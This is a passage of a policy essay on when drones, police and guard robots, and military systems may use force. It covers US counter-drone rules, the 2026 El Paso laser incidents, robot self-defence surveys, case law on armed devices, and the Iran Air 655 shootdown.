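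Requiring a current indicator is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because the indicator need not establish a threat on its own. If drones have dropped drugs into a prison yard on several Friday nights, a new detection there on a Friday night can be the current indicator, and the history can supply most of the remaining evidence. This inference is sound if nearly every night flight over that prison carries contraband, because the history then gives the base rate. It is unreliable beside a popular park, where an officer may remember two smugglers but forget a hundred hobbyists who also flew there. The requirement still prevents an agency from disabling a drone solely because other drones caused trouble there last month.

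An officer must then choose the least disruptive means that will work, and should warn the pilot first if time and equipment allow. The response must not create a greater risk to public safety than the drone does. Comparing those risks properly requires taking probability into account, which the rule does not explicitly require. An officer who compares the worst thing a drone could be carrying with the most likely effect of its wreckage will nearly always decide to act. Under the rule for weighing false alarms against missed attacks, if bringing down a harmless drone over a crowd is a tenth as bad as missing an attack, the officer should act only if the chance of an attack is above about 9%, but an officer can articulate a risk far smaller than that.

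The rule also restricts who may act. Detecting drones requires an online course. Disabling one requires a remote pilot's certificate and, for most officers, a two-week residential course. The certified officer must carry out the action personally. Someone who has taken only the online course may not disable a drone, even in an emergency.

### A lost drone, a news drone, a delivery drone and a balloon

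Suppose a hobby drone loses its radio link and drifts towards a full stadium. It is probably a credible threat, even though the pilot means no harm, because an officer can easily explain the risk that it might fall on someone. But disabling it would not be sensible, because jamming a link that has already failed would achieve nothing and shooting the drone could bring it down on the crowd. The better response is to track it, clear the seats below and try to find the pilot.

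A news drone over a protest has more protection. The First Amendment generally protects filming in public, and officers may not count protected activity as evidence of a credible threat, so they can't treat the camera or the pilot's interest in the police line as suspicious. They may still count a breach of a flight restriction or a dangerously low pass over the crowd. If the FAA imposes a restriction during the protest, a flight that was lawful when it began can become evidence of a threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rule forbids using these powers "solely" to interfere with people exercising First Amendment rights. An officer with mixed motives may therefore still be able to use them. A better rule would require evidence of danger to someone, beyond the breach itself, before police disable a drone that is plainly covering the news.

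If a delivery drone leaves its route and heads for an electricity substation, its approach is an indicator of a threat, but its parcel shouldn't be treated as one, because the payload indicator covers only equipment inconsistent with ordinary recreational or commercial use. An officer who can identify the company should call it. If nobody answers and the drone keeps coming, the officer could probably articulate a risk to the substation, and taking control to land the drone in an empty field might be proportionate. Destroying it would be hard to justify without some sign that the parcel was dangerous or that a collision would do serious damage.

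A drifting balloon probably isn't what Congress meant by an unmanned aircraft, but an officer may mistake it for one. The definition seems to excuse a reasonable mistake, although the statute refers to a threat posed by a drone. A balloon can approach a protected place and cannot respond to a warning, so it can show two of the listed indicators. The officer should check whether it is moving with the wind and whether it is sending radio signals. A drone flying a programmed route may also send no signals, but the lack of signals together with movement at exactly the speed of the wind is strong evidence of a balloon.

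Local police could do little to a balloon. According to MeriTalk's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*, the Justice and Homeland Security departments expect the first authorised technologies to be radio detection, jamming and the takeover of control signals. None of these can bring down a balloon, although a laser can.

### The shootings near El Paso

In February 2026 US officials twice fired lasers near El Paso, Texas, apparently at a harmless target both times. The new rule did not yet exist. Even if it had, it would not have applied, because it doesn't cover federal agencies.

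Late on 10 February, the FAA announced it was closing the airspace around El Paso for ten days. The closure covered a radius of 10 nautical miles, from the ground up to about 18,000 feet, according to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*. The FAA lifted the closure the next morning. El Paso's mayor said medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

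Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed the airspace closure on a Mexican cartel's drone and said the threat had been neutralised. Veronica Escobar, who represents the area in Congress, replied that this was not what Congress had been told. One more drone would also hardly explain closing a city's airspace, since the Pentagon counts over 1,000 incursions a month at the border, according to Reuters (2026).

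Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told NPR the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a laser against a suspected cartel drone, and that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff* collects similar accounts from other news organisations. Their sources said that border officials fired the laser before the FAA had time to assess the danger to passenger aircraft, although the FAA and the Pentagon had planned a meeting on that subject for 20 February.

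Reports differ on whether the laser hit anything. Sources for NPR and CBS News said it brought the balloon down, but *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (Michigan Public, 2026), an Associated Press report, states that it hit no target. The balloon account is credible because several news organisations reported it separately, though they may have relied on some of the same people. It is less certain than the closure, which the FAA announced publicly.

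On 25 February the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of the first incident. Evidence for this second mistake is much stronger, because senior members of Congress said they had received official notice of it. In a joint statement, the FAA, the border agency and the Pentagon acknowledged acting against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure did not affect commercial flights.

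The explanation for the second mistake again depends on an unnamed official. FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites a New York Times account of a preliminary internal report. According to that report, the border agency had not told the military it was flying there, so the military treated the drone as unknown.

If that is right, the people who fired may have acted reasonably given what they knew. An unidentified drone in military airspace near a smuggling route is suspicious. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, nearly 150 a day. But a test based on what operators knew does little to correct an organisation that failed to give them the facts. A shared list of government flights would probably have prevented the mistake more reliably than a stricter definition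 of a threat.

The high number of smugglers' drones is less conclusive in the first case, because it is much stronger evidence that a drone over the border belongs to a smuggler than that a distant shiny object is a drone at all. Even a real cartel drone might only have been watching the border or carrying drugs, which would hardly justify endangering an airliner. Federal law also required the border agency to coordinate with the FAA before any action that might affect aviation safety.

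### What officials have found since

Leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged "serious interagency failures and missteps" at a classified briefing on 4 March, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). This is the strongest evidence that coordination went wrong, though the letter does not establish the first laser's target. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents jointly.

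After watching demonstrations in March, the FAA (2026) announced on 10 April that the laser system did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". That finding applies to a system with proper safety controls, and does not establish that anyone used those controls in February. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters on the agreement that accompanied the announcement, wrote that the military had "errantly" shot down the government drone.

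Little information was public even in June, when *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report* (Lopez, 2026) described a New Mexico congressman's attempt to make the Pentagon report on its coordination with Homeland Security. That month the Pentagon's inspector general also announced a review of how well the military's counter-drone systems work together, though it is not specifically about El Paso (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

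### The case for the rule and the case against it

The best argument for letting local police act is that they can respond quickly. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers a kilometre in just over a minute, and federal teams cannot attend every large event. Drones have already dropped drugs and weapons into prisons, and one could drop a bomb on a crowd. If officers had to be nearly certain of an attack before acting, they would usually be too late.

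A low standard is also easier to defend when the response is mild. If police take over a drone's controls and land it intact, a harmless pilot loses some time and perhaps the chance to take a photograph. But the definition of a credible threat is the same whatever the weapon. If the departments later authorise lasers or projectiles for local police, only the proportionality rule will limit when police can shoot down a drone over an articulable risk. Any such authorisation should require stronger evidence before police use those weapons.

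Training is the most immediate problem. By 1 July 2026 the FBI's national centre in Alabama had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. They support a standard curriculum but want it taught at more sites, which the Attorney General already has the power to authorise.

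The Justice Department admitted in June that delays in starting the programme had left too few trained officers for the summer's large events. In its *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), it told prosecutors not to charge untrained officers who detected or tracked drones before 1 December 2026, if training was all they lacked. The policy did not cover jamming or force. That limit was sensible, but the policy weakens the departments' argument that the rule is safe because every operator completes the training first.

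Counter-drone equipment can also endanger aircraft by interfering with navigation or dazzling a pilot with a laser. Local agencies must coordinate with the FAA before an operation and notify air traffic control within five minutes of switching on a system that can disable drones. An airliner at 250 knots covers about 39 km in five minutes, so the earlier coordination matters far more than the notification. Knowingly skipping either step can lead to a fine of up to $100,000 or suspension of the agency's powers.

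Public comments on the rule closed on 4 September. On 9 November five federal departments agreed on a common process for checking that counter-drone technology does not interfere with aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). The process addresses the main failure at El Paso but does not change the definition of a credible threat. Telling the targets apart also remains difficult. More than a million drones were on the federal register in December 2024, and most flights are legal, as Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) points out.

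### How France draws the line

A French law on terrorism and intelligence adopted a different test in July 2021. It allows state services to jam a drone when there is an imminent threat and jamming is required for public order, defence, national security or the justice system. They may also jam a drone to stop it from flying over a prohibited area, without having to show an imminent threat. The law left the details to a decree that was supposed to keep jamming necessary and proportionate.

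The French test is stricter than the American one outside prohibited areas and looser inside them. If a delivery drone strayed towards an unrestricted building, French officers would find it harder to justify jamming it, because they would need an imminent threat and not just an articulable risk. Over a prohibited site, they would not have to decide whether a lost hobby drone was hostile.

A boundary on a map is easy to check, like a distance limit around a factory robot, but a drone crossing it is very weak evidence of what the operator intends. The crossing is therefore a reasonable ground for forcing the drone to land, but a poor one for shooting it down over people.

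## Whether guard, police and care robots may use force

A robot that uses force on the wrong person injures an innocent person, while an official who brings down a harmless drone usually destroys only property. Most guard robots only patrol, record and call for help, so the question of whether they may use force has rarely come up. But American police have killed a man with a robot, and some schools are installing drones that can ram an attacker or spray him with pepper gel.

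### Protecting a person, a machine or a building

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines robot self-defence as force that a robot uses to protect a person in its care from an attacker who poses an immediate physical danger, when safe retreat is impossible. The term is slightly misleading, because the robot is defending someone else. The paper concerns robots with other jobs, such as a cleaning robot, a care robot or a driverless car that happens to be nearby when an attack begins.

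The definition is stricter than the law for people in one respect, because most American states do not require a person to retreat before using force. The definition is also vague about who is in a robot's care. If two residents of a care home fight, the robot is responsible for both of them.

A robot that hits back to save itself falls outside the definition of robot self-defence, because someone can repair or replace it. A machine on which a life depends, such as one helping a patient to breathe, would be an exception, because an attack on it also endangers the person. Defending property is mostly excluded too. Cooney and colleagues suggest that future robots might prevent arson or the theft of a gun, which can endanger people, but tackling a shoplifter does not count.

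### What people in Japan and the United States accept

Cooney and colleagues surveyed 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. After removing invalid responses, they kept 299 from Japan and 249 from the United States. Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in random order. In every video, an attacker targeted a victim and a defender intervened. Participants then rated how much they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

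| Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defence | Country that accepted it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Humanoid | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Driverless car | Human | Non-lethal | Push | United States |
| Human | Humanoid | Non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
| Humanoid | Humanoid | Non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
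| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Lethal | United States |
| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Push | Japan |
| Humanoid | Human | Lethal | Disarming | Japan |

People in both countries were most willing to accept a humanoid that answered a lethal attack by pushing or disarming the attacker, and least willing to accept the car and the humanoid that used lethal force. The Japanese rating of the car was the only average below the neutral point. Only Japanese participants significantly preferred a human defender to a humanoid one. The two countries' average ratings across all eight videos did not differ significantly.

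The national differences may partly reflect who took part. About 69% of the Americans were men, compared with 48% of the Japanese, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to favour firearms and the use of force more than women do. The American participants came from Amazon's crowdworking site, and the researchers discarded 19% of their responses, compared with less than 2% in Japan.

A more basic limit is that viewers of the videos could see who the attacker was, and the robot never hit the wrong person. The survey is decent evidence that people don't object in principle to a robot that protects someone, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would accept one that sometimes tackles the victim by mistake.

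### The case for making a robot wait

Human self-defence law makes allowances for fear. In *Brown v. United States* (1921), the US Supreme Court reasoned that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". That excuse doesn't cover a robot, which has no life to lose and doesn't need to be afraid. A robot can step between two people and take a blow while it gathers more evidence, which would be a lot to ask of a human bystander. On this argument, a robot should have to be surer of the threat than a person would before it uses force.

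A human victim can't be repaired the way a robot can. If a robot waits for a second stab before acting, it reduces its risk of using force by mistake, but it lets the victim be hurt again.

Whether a robot should wait for more evidence depends mainly on what it would otherwise do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a man is stabbing a woman, and one more second of observation would show for certain whether he is. If he is, there is a 20% chance that she will suffer a fatal wound in that second. Acting at once carries a 30% chance of hurting an innocent man, while waiting carries a 14% chance (70% × 20%) that she dies because the robot didn't help in time. Waiting is therefore better only if her death is less than about twice as bad as what the robot would do to him. A robot that would shoot him should wait, because the two harms are about equal, but one that would shove him should do so immediately,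 because her death is far worse than a shove.

The argument for a stricter standard is strong for lethal force but rather weak for a push. It also depends on the robot gaining useful evidence by waiting another second, which often doesn't happen.

### Mistaking the victim for the attacker

A robot that arrives in the middle of a fight may mistake the victim for the attacker, because she is on top or is holding a knife that she has just taken from him. Human helpers make the same mistake. In *People v. Young* (1962), New York's highest court restored the assault conviction of a man who had gone to help a teenager struggling with two men, unaware that they were plainclothes detectives. New York later changed its law to protect helpers whose mistake is reasonable.

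Restraining the wrong person can be worse than doing nothing, because a robot that pins the victim's arms leaves her defenceless. Suppose that the victim always escapes injury if the robot holds the attacker, and is always injured if it holds her. Counting only her injuries, the robot should hold someone only if its chance of choosing wrongly is lower than her chance of being hurt without its help. If she has an 80% chance of escaping unhurt by herself, the robot must be more than 80% sure who the attacker is.

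Some responses don't require the robot to choose between the two people. It can sound an alarm, switch on bright lights, unlock a door or move between them. The robot should try these first, provided they work. Cooney and colleagues mention a woman who pressed the emergency button on a security robot in 2019 to report a fight and found that it was not connected to the police. A robot like that can do harm by making people think help is coming.

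### A play fight, an embrace, a restraint and a kick

Two teenagers wrestling on a lawn can look much like an assault. Waiting does little harm, because neither is doing the other much damage, and a robot can ask whether they are all right. The stricter standard works well in this case, but the robot should stop waiting if one of them picks up a brick.

An embrace from behind is harder to read, because an arm around the neck may be a hug or a stranglehold. Pressure on the arteries of the neck can make a person unconscious in about ten seconds, so the robot has time to ask a question but not to investigate at length. A person being strangled may be unable to answer, and a victim of domestic abuse may say that nothing is wrong because she fears what will happen later. If the person is silent and claws at the arm, the robot would be justified in pulling the arm away, which does a hugging couple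 little harm, but not in striking anyone.

In a hospital, three nurses may hold down a confused patient who is pulling out a breathing tube. If his care robot's software treats his struggling and shouts for help as signs of an attack, it will wrongly assign a higher probability to an attack the longer he struggles. Waiting helps only if the robot gets a different kind of evidence, such as the patient's records or information from a doctor on call. Exempting everyone in a nurse's uniform would prevent this false alarm, but the robot would then ignore any nurse who really was abusing a patient. The best response is probably to call someone from outside the room and keep a recording.

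When someone kicks the robot itself, no person needs protection and the robot should move away. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) notes that people have attacked robots in public without provocation, so designers should expect this. A robot that hit back could injure someone who had broken no law, because, as Zhu and colleagues argue, a person who strikes an unfamiliar robot may be acting in justified self-defence. In *By Air or by Land*, a research poster about armed legged robots, Zhu and Johnson object that any retaliation implies that the robot has a right to defend itself. They also doubt that current robots could correctly judge why a person had knocked them over. Joint sensors cannot distinguish a shove from a stumble, which supports this doubt.

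Cooney and colleagues propose similar conditions. Force could be permissible if the robot faces an actual or imminent threat that nothing milder would stop, if intervening is expected to do less harm than staying out, and if the robot's abilities are reliable enough. They think most current robots would fail the last condition.

### Spring guns and guard robots

American courts have had to decide when a machine may injure an intruder while its owner is away. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves had broken into several times. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door, so that anyone who opened the door would be shot in the legs. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, lost much of the flesh and bone in one leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld his award of $30,000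 in damages.

The court's principle was that an owner may not use a device to do what he would have no right to do in person. Since he may not shoot a thief merely to save some jars, he may not set a gun to do it. By the same principle, a guard robot in an empty warehouse may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure a burglar, but it could still lock doors, sound an alarm and perhaps block the way.

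The principle is less clear when someone is inside. If an intruder attacks a child and a parent would be entitled to hit the intruder, the owner could argue that a robot may do so too. California's supreme court rejected this kind of argument for deadly traps in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a criminal case about a pistol rigged to fire at anyone who opened a garage. The court reasoned that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while a trap will also shoot a child or a firefighter.

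Unlike spring guns, robots can gather evidence before acting. Cooney and colleagues report that Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, has argued against treating the two alike for this reason. Her argument is reasonable for robots that can reliably tell a firefighter from a burglar, but an owner who relies on that ability should have to prove it with tests in smoke and darkness. Until then, the spring-gun rule seems right for private guard and care robots.

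### Police force when no officer is in danger

In the United States, the constitutional test for police use of force comes from a case that began with a false alarm. In 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, to buy orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car in which a friend was driving Graham. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he suffered a broken foot and other injuries.

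In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting or trying to escape. They also allow for the split-second decisions officers must often make. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) forbids killing a fleeing suspect unless officers have good reason to think he is seriously dangerous.

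If the police send a robot and stay behind a wall, the suspect may pose no immediate threat to them. The threat to other people still counts, so a robot could lawfully stop a man who is shooting hostages. But if the suspect is alone in a locked room, much of the usual justification for force no longer applies. Courts also make allowance for split-second decisions, but an operator watching a screen from safety has a weaker claim to it. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to consider everything that led up to the use of force as well as the final moment, so they can ask why the police didn't use the robot to talk and wait.

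The reasonable-officer test fits a remotely controlled robot fairly well because a human officer makes the decision, but it doesn't fit a robot that decides for itself, since nobody knows what a reasonable officer would have done with the robot's sensors and without its errors. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) warns that requiring human approval may not solve this, because an officer who can't tell how the software reached its recommendation has little basis for rejecting it.

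### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and wounded several more. After a standoff, the police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a Remotec F-5, a remotely controlled bomb disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. According to Joh, this was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

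The attack was the officers' act, since the robot made no decisions. Johnson had told negotiators that he had planted bombs and would kill more officers, so there is a good case that he was still a serious threat. It is harder to say whether the threat was immediate, because he was cornered and the police were under cover. The same robot could have carried a phone or a camera instead. A grand jury declined to indict the officers in 2018, but no court ruled on whether a robot's ability to keep officers out of danger made it more reasonable to wait.

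On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy letting the police use robots for potentially lethal force, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The police did not plan to give robots guns but wanted the option of explosives. Fortune (2022) reports that only a few high-ranking officers could authorise lethal use, when lives were at stake and after they had tried other tactics or concluded that these would fail. KQED reports that one opponent, Dean Preston, told the board that police already used unjustified deadly force disproportionately against Black and brown people.

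A week later, after protests, the board unanimously reversed itself. It banned lethal use "for now" and sent the matter back to a committee, according to a second Fortune article (2022). The ban appears to be still in force. On 30 June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026) passed a resolution that does not single out robots. It approved the police department's latest equipment report and authorised continued use of the equipment as the report describes.

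The policy the board abandoned was narrower than its critics sometimes suggested and stricter than the constitutional test. Its weakness was that "lives at stake" describes nearly every armed standoff. A better rule would also have required police to explain why they could not keep waiting.

New York's police department bars its officers from arming robots, but it could change that policy on its own. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* describes a proposal by Councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez to make the ban permanent and to forbid any use of a robot that is likely to injure someone. Her bill would not cover drones.

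### The manufacturers' pledge and the laws that may replace it

In October 2022 six robot makers promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* lists the signatories as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree.

Such a pledge does not bind customers. Cooney and colleagues record that earlier in 2022 the Russian military had displayed a robot dog, based on a Unitree machine, with a grenade launcher on its back. The pledge also does not bind companies that never signed it. Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said in 2026 that it was misguided for his company to bar the military from arming its products. Homeland Security News Wire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*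 concludes that whether American police arm their drones now depends more on companies' ethics than on legislation. The pledge covers only weapons, so it does not address cases like the one in Urumqi, where a humanoid robot, probably a Unitree, kicked a boy.

Boston Dynamics has since supported a bill to ban armed robots in Massachusetts, its home state. The bill, the House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to build, sell, own or operate a robot fitted with a weapon, with a minimum sentence of 18 months. Chemical irritants would count as weapons. The armed forces would be exempt, and the attorney general could grant waivers for purposes such as education.

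Athol Daily News (2026) reports that police could still use armed robots against imminent threats, but the text is narrower. It lets police use them to deal with explosives, and to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It contains no exemption for using an armed robot against a person, so a repeat of the Dallas killing would apparently be illegal. A court might still have to decide whether officers may use one to blow up a door when they know a gunman is behind it.

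The bill also bans anyone, including the police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. This would outlaw one of the gentler forms of robot self-defence, in which a humanoid holds an attacker until help arrives, while a brief push might remain legal. The ban could also apply to a care robot that holds a confused patient to stop him falling out of bed. An exception for preventing immediate injury would fix that, but legislators would then have to specify how certain the robot must be that an injury is about to happen.

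The House passed the bill 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026. The Senate referred it to a committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), and it was still there at the end of August, after the formal session had ended. California's legislature passed a similar bill unanimously in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it restricted the police too much.

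Some US laws restrict armed police drones. A North Dakota law of 2015 bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons, and Virginia forbids its state and local agencies to deploy weaponised drones almost anywhere. Federal law also prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without FAA permission. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, claims in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots. This is wrong for drones but much closer to the truth for robots on the ground.

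### Drones against school attackers

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells schools a system called Campus Guardian Angel, which keeps small plastic drones in boxes inside the building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that at least nine schools would have the system that year, five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. The drones can reach an attacker within 15 seconds, flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram him at 60 mph. The first school, Deltona High in Florida, planned to install 39 drones for 1,700 students, according to Blad (2026), who calls the system unproven.

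A staff member starts the response with an app or a panic button, and professional pilots then fly the drones remotely, as Campus Security Today's *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (2026) explains. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) adds that a camera whose software detects a weapon can also trigger the system. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), the company's chief executive says the drone first sounds a siren and tells the person to drop the gun and surrender, then uses pepper spray if he doesn't.

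This comes close to robot self-defence as Cooney and colleagues define it, except that people make the decisions. It also suits a machine unusually well, because the pilot is in no danger and can look carefully before acting. A shooter may kill someone every few seconds, so a quick and fairly mild response is very valuable.

The company calls the drones non-lethal, but a blow to the face from one could blind someone. If a drone weighs half a kilogram, at 60 mph it has about one and a half times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph. Ramming should therefore require much better evidence than sounding a siren does.

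The most worrying risk is that the pilot will target the wrong person. Florida requires an armed officer or guard at every public school, so a real shooting there will usually involve at least two people with guns, and a pilot who blinds the guard by mistake would help the killer. An order to surrender is a sensible check, but a deaf student may not hear it and a terrified one may run. False alarms from the cameras will also greatly outnumber shootings, because hardly any school has a shooting in a given year. A camera alert should send a drone to look, and only a pilot who has seen someone threatening people with a weapon should be able to use force.

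EFF objects that antagonising an active shooter with a small drone is dangerous. It notes that Axon, which makes Tasers, paused its plan for Taser-armed school drones after a public backlash. The objection is plausible, but someone who is already shooting children may not become much more dangerous, and a distraction of a few seconds could let a class escape. Demonstrations on mannequins can't settle the matter, so before more states pay for the drones, the company selling them should run unannounced drills with actors, including armed guards and students holding phones or tools, and publish how often its pilots target the wrong person.

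## Hostile act and hostile intent in war

American troops may fire before anyone fires at them. The standing rules of engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff last reissued in 2005, let them use force in self-defence against anyone who commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent.

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people or property they have orders to protect. It also includes force used directly to impede their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of such force. Soldiers infer it from what they can see, such as a car speeding at a checkpoint or a man setting up a mortar, and don't have to know what the person is thinking.

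### How soon is imminent

Under the US rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. Troops judge it from all the facts they know at the time. Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, relays a German commander's example. A known bomb-maker is working in a remote area where the roads are so bad that his bomb could not reach any troops for days. The commander thought American forces, but not German forces, would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target. In the private law of self-defence, a harm that is days away would not be imminent.

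Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, traces this broad reading to the Cold War, when the rules were guidance for warships. An attack on a warship can amount to an attack on the country, so the drafters borrowed the law of national self-defense. Corn, then a US Army lawyer, argues that this law doesn't fit an infantry platoon guarding food aid from bandits. As the US government claimed more freedom to strike first as a nation, individual soldiers gained the same freedom.

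### Diggers, phones and jerry cans

Gaston's study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, compares how American, British, French and German troops in Afghanistan dealt with ambiguous behaviour. It draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers.

| Behaviour | American troops | Most European troops |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seems about to fire | Could fire first | Could fire first only if the attack was immediate |
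| A man fires, then drops his gun | Could fire | Hesitated, or could not fire |
| Someone digs beside a road | Could fire with some evidence of a bomb | Would not fire |
| Someone watches troops and talks on a phone | Could fire if other signs pointed to an attack | Could not fire without specific information that he was directing one |
| Someone merely carries a weapon | Not enough | Not enough |

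The difference was partly one of legal category. Americans may always use force in self-defence against hostile intent. The Europeans classed shooting at a less immediate threat as offensive force, which needed separate authorisation that commanders often withheld.

A US Army study centre found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan occurred in self-defence situations, and a Pentagon study named mistaken perceptions of hostile intent as a leading cause. Gaston describes US soldiers who shot a man crossing a river because he had a yellow jerry can, which can hold water or a home-made bomb. He had no weapon or bomb parts. In another case, four women were cutting grass when a platoon commander mistook their sickles for weapons, and his troops hit the women with an anti-tank missile.

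Aircrews watching from a distance through a camera have also misjudged threats. In Iraq in 2007, a US helicopter crew mistook photographers' equipment for rifles and a grenade launcher and killed two Reuters employees and ten other civilians. The crew asked for permission to fire because the men seemed to have weapons, although most of the American soldiers and lawyers Gaston interviewed said that possessing a weapon was not by itself hostile intent.

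Troops improved with experience. Early in the Iraq war, one US commander said, "just having a shovel was enough". Soldiers later learned the base rate, in the sense used earlier for detectors, when they found out that Iraqi farmers dig at night to avoid the heat.

The American rule may not explain all of this. US troops often served longer tours in more violent areas, and they more often had intercepted calls to confirm a suspicion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Narrow rules can also lead to harm. A human rights investigator told Gaston that armed gangs in the Central African Republic taunted French soldiers because they knew the soldiers' orders would stop them from intervening. Still, where farmers outnumber bombers, a rule that lets soldiers shoot someone just for having a shovel will lead them to kill farmers.

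### Iran Air 655

The best-documented mistake about hostile intent followed a missed threat. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not fire. Afterwards the US Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

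| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude just before firing | About 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 455 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code associated with F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside the airway, a few miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners usually flew |

The sensors correctly reported the height, the speed and the civilian code. The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had to manually set the range at which the equipment received replies, and he seems to have kept it set to the airport after the Airbus had gone, so it could have picked up a fighter on the ground. A sailor also checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

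After someone called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit that belief. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment" and suggested that stress had led people to distort the data without realising it. The equipment made this easier because the large displays in the control room did not show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small screen.

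Several of the remaining signs were accurate but did not indicate hostile intent. The aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters, it was heading towards the ship, and it did not answer radio calls. But any airliner on that route would have flown towards the ship. Seven of the cruiser's ten calls went out on a military frequency that the Airbus couldn't receive. The other three, on the civilian distress frequency, were addressed to an unidentified aircraft, and the pilots may not have realised that this meant theirs.

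The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby and tracked the same aircraft, judged it no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, it was sending out no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little known ability to attack ships. So it was possible at the time to interpret much the same evidence differently.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. That finding is easier to accept for the captain, who had bad information and an aircraft less than two minutes away, than for the ship as a whole. If "the facts known at the time" means what the captain was told, almost any shot can count as reasonable when the crew misreads its own screens.

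### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misinterpreted correct data from the ship's combat system. Fifteen years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's own software misidentified aircraft. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and at the time it could classify a target and fire with little human involvement.

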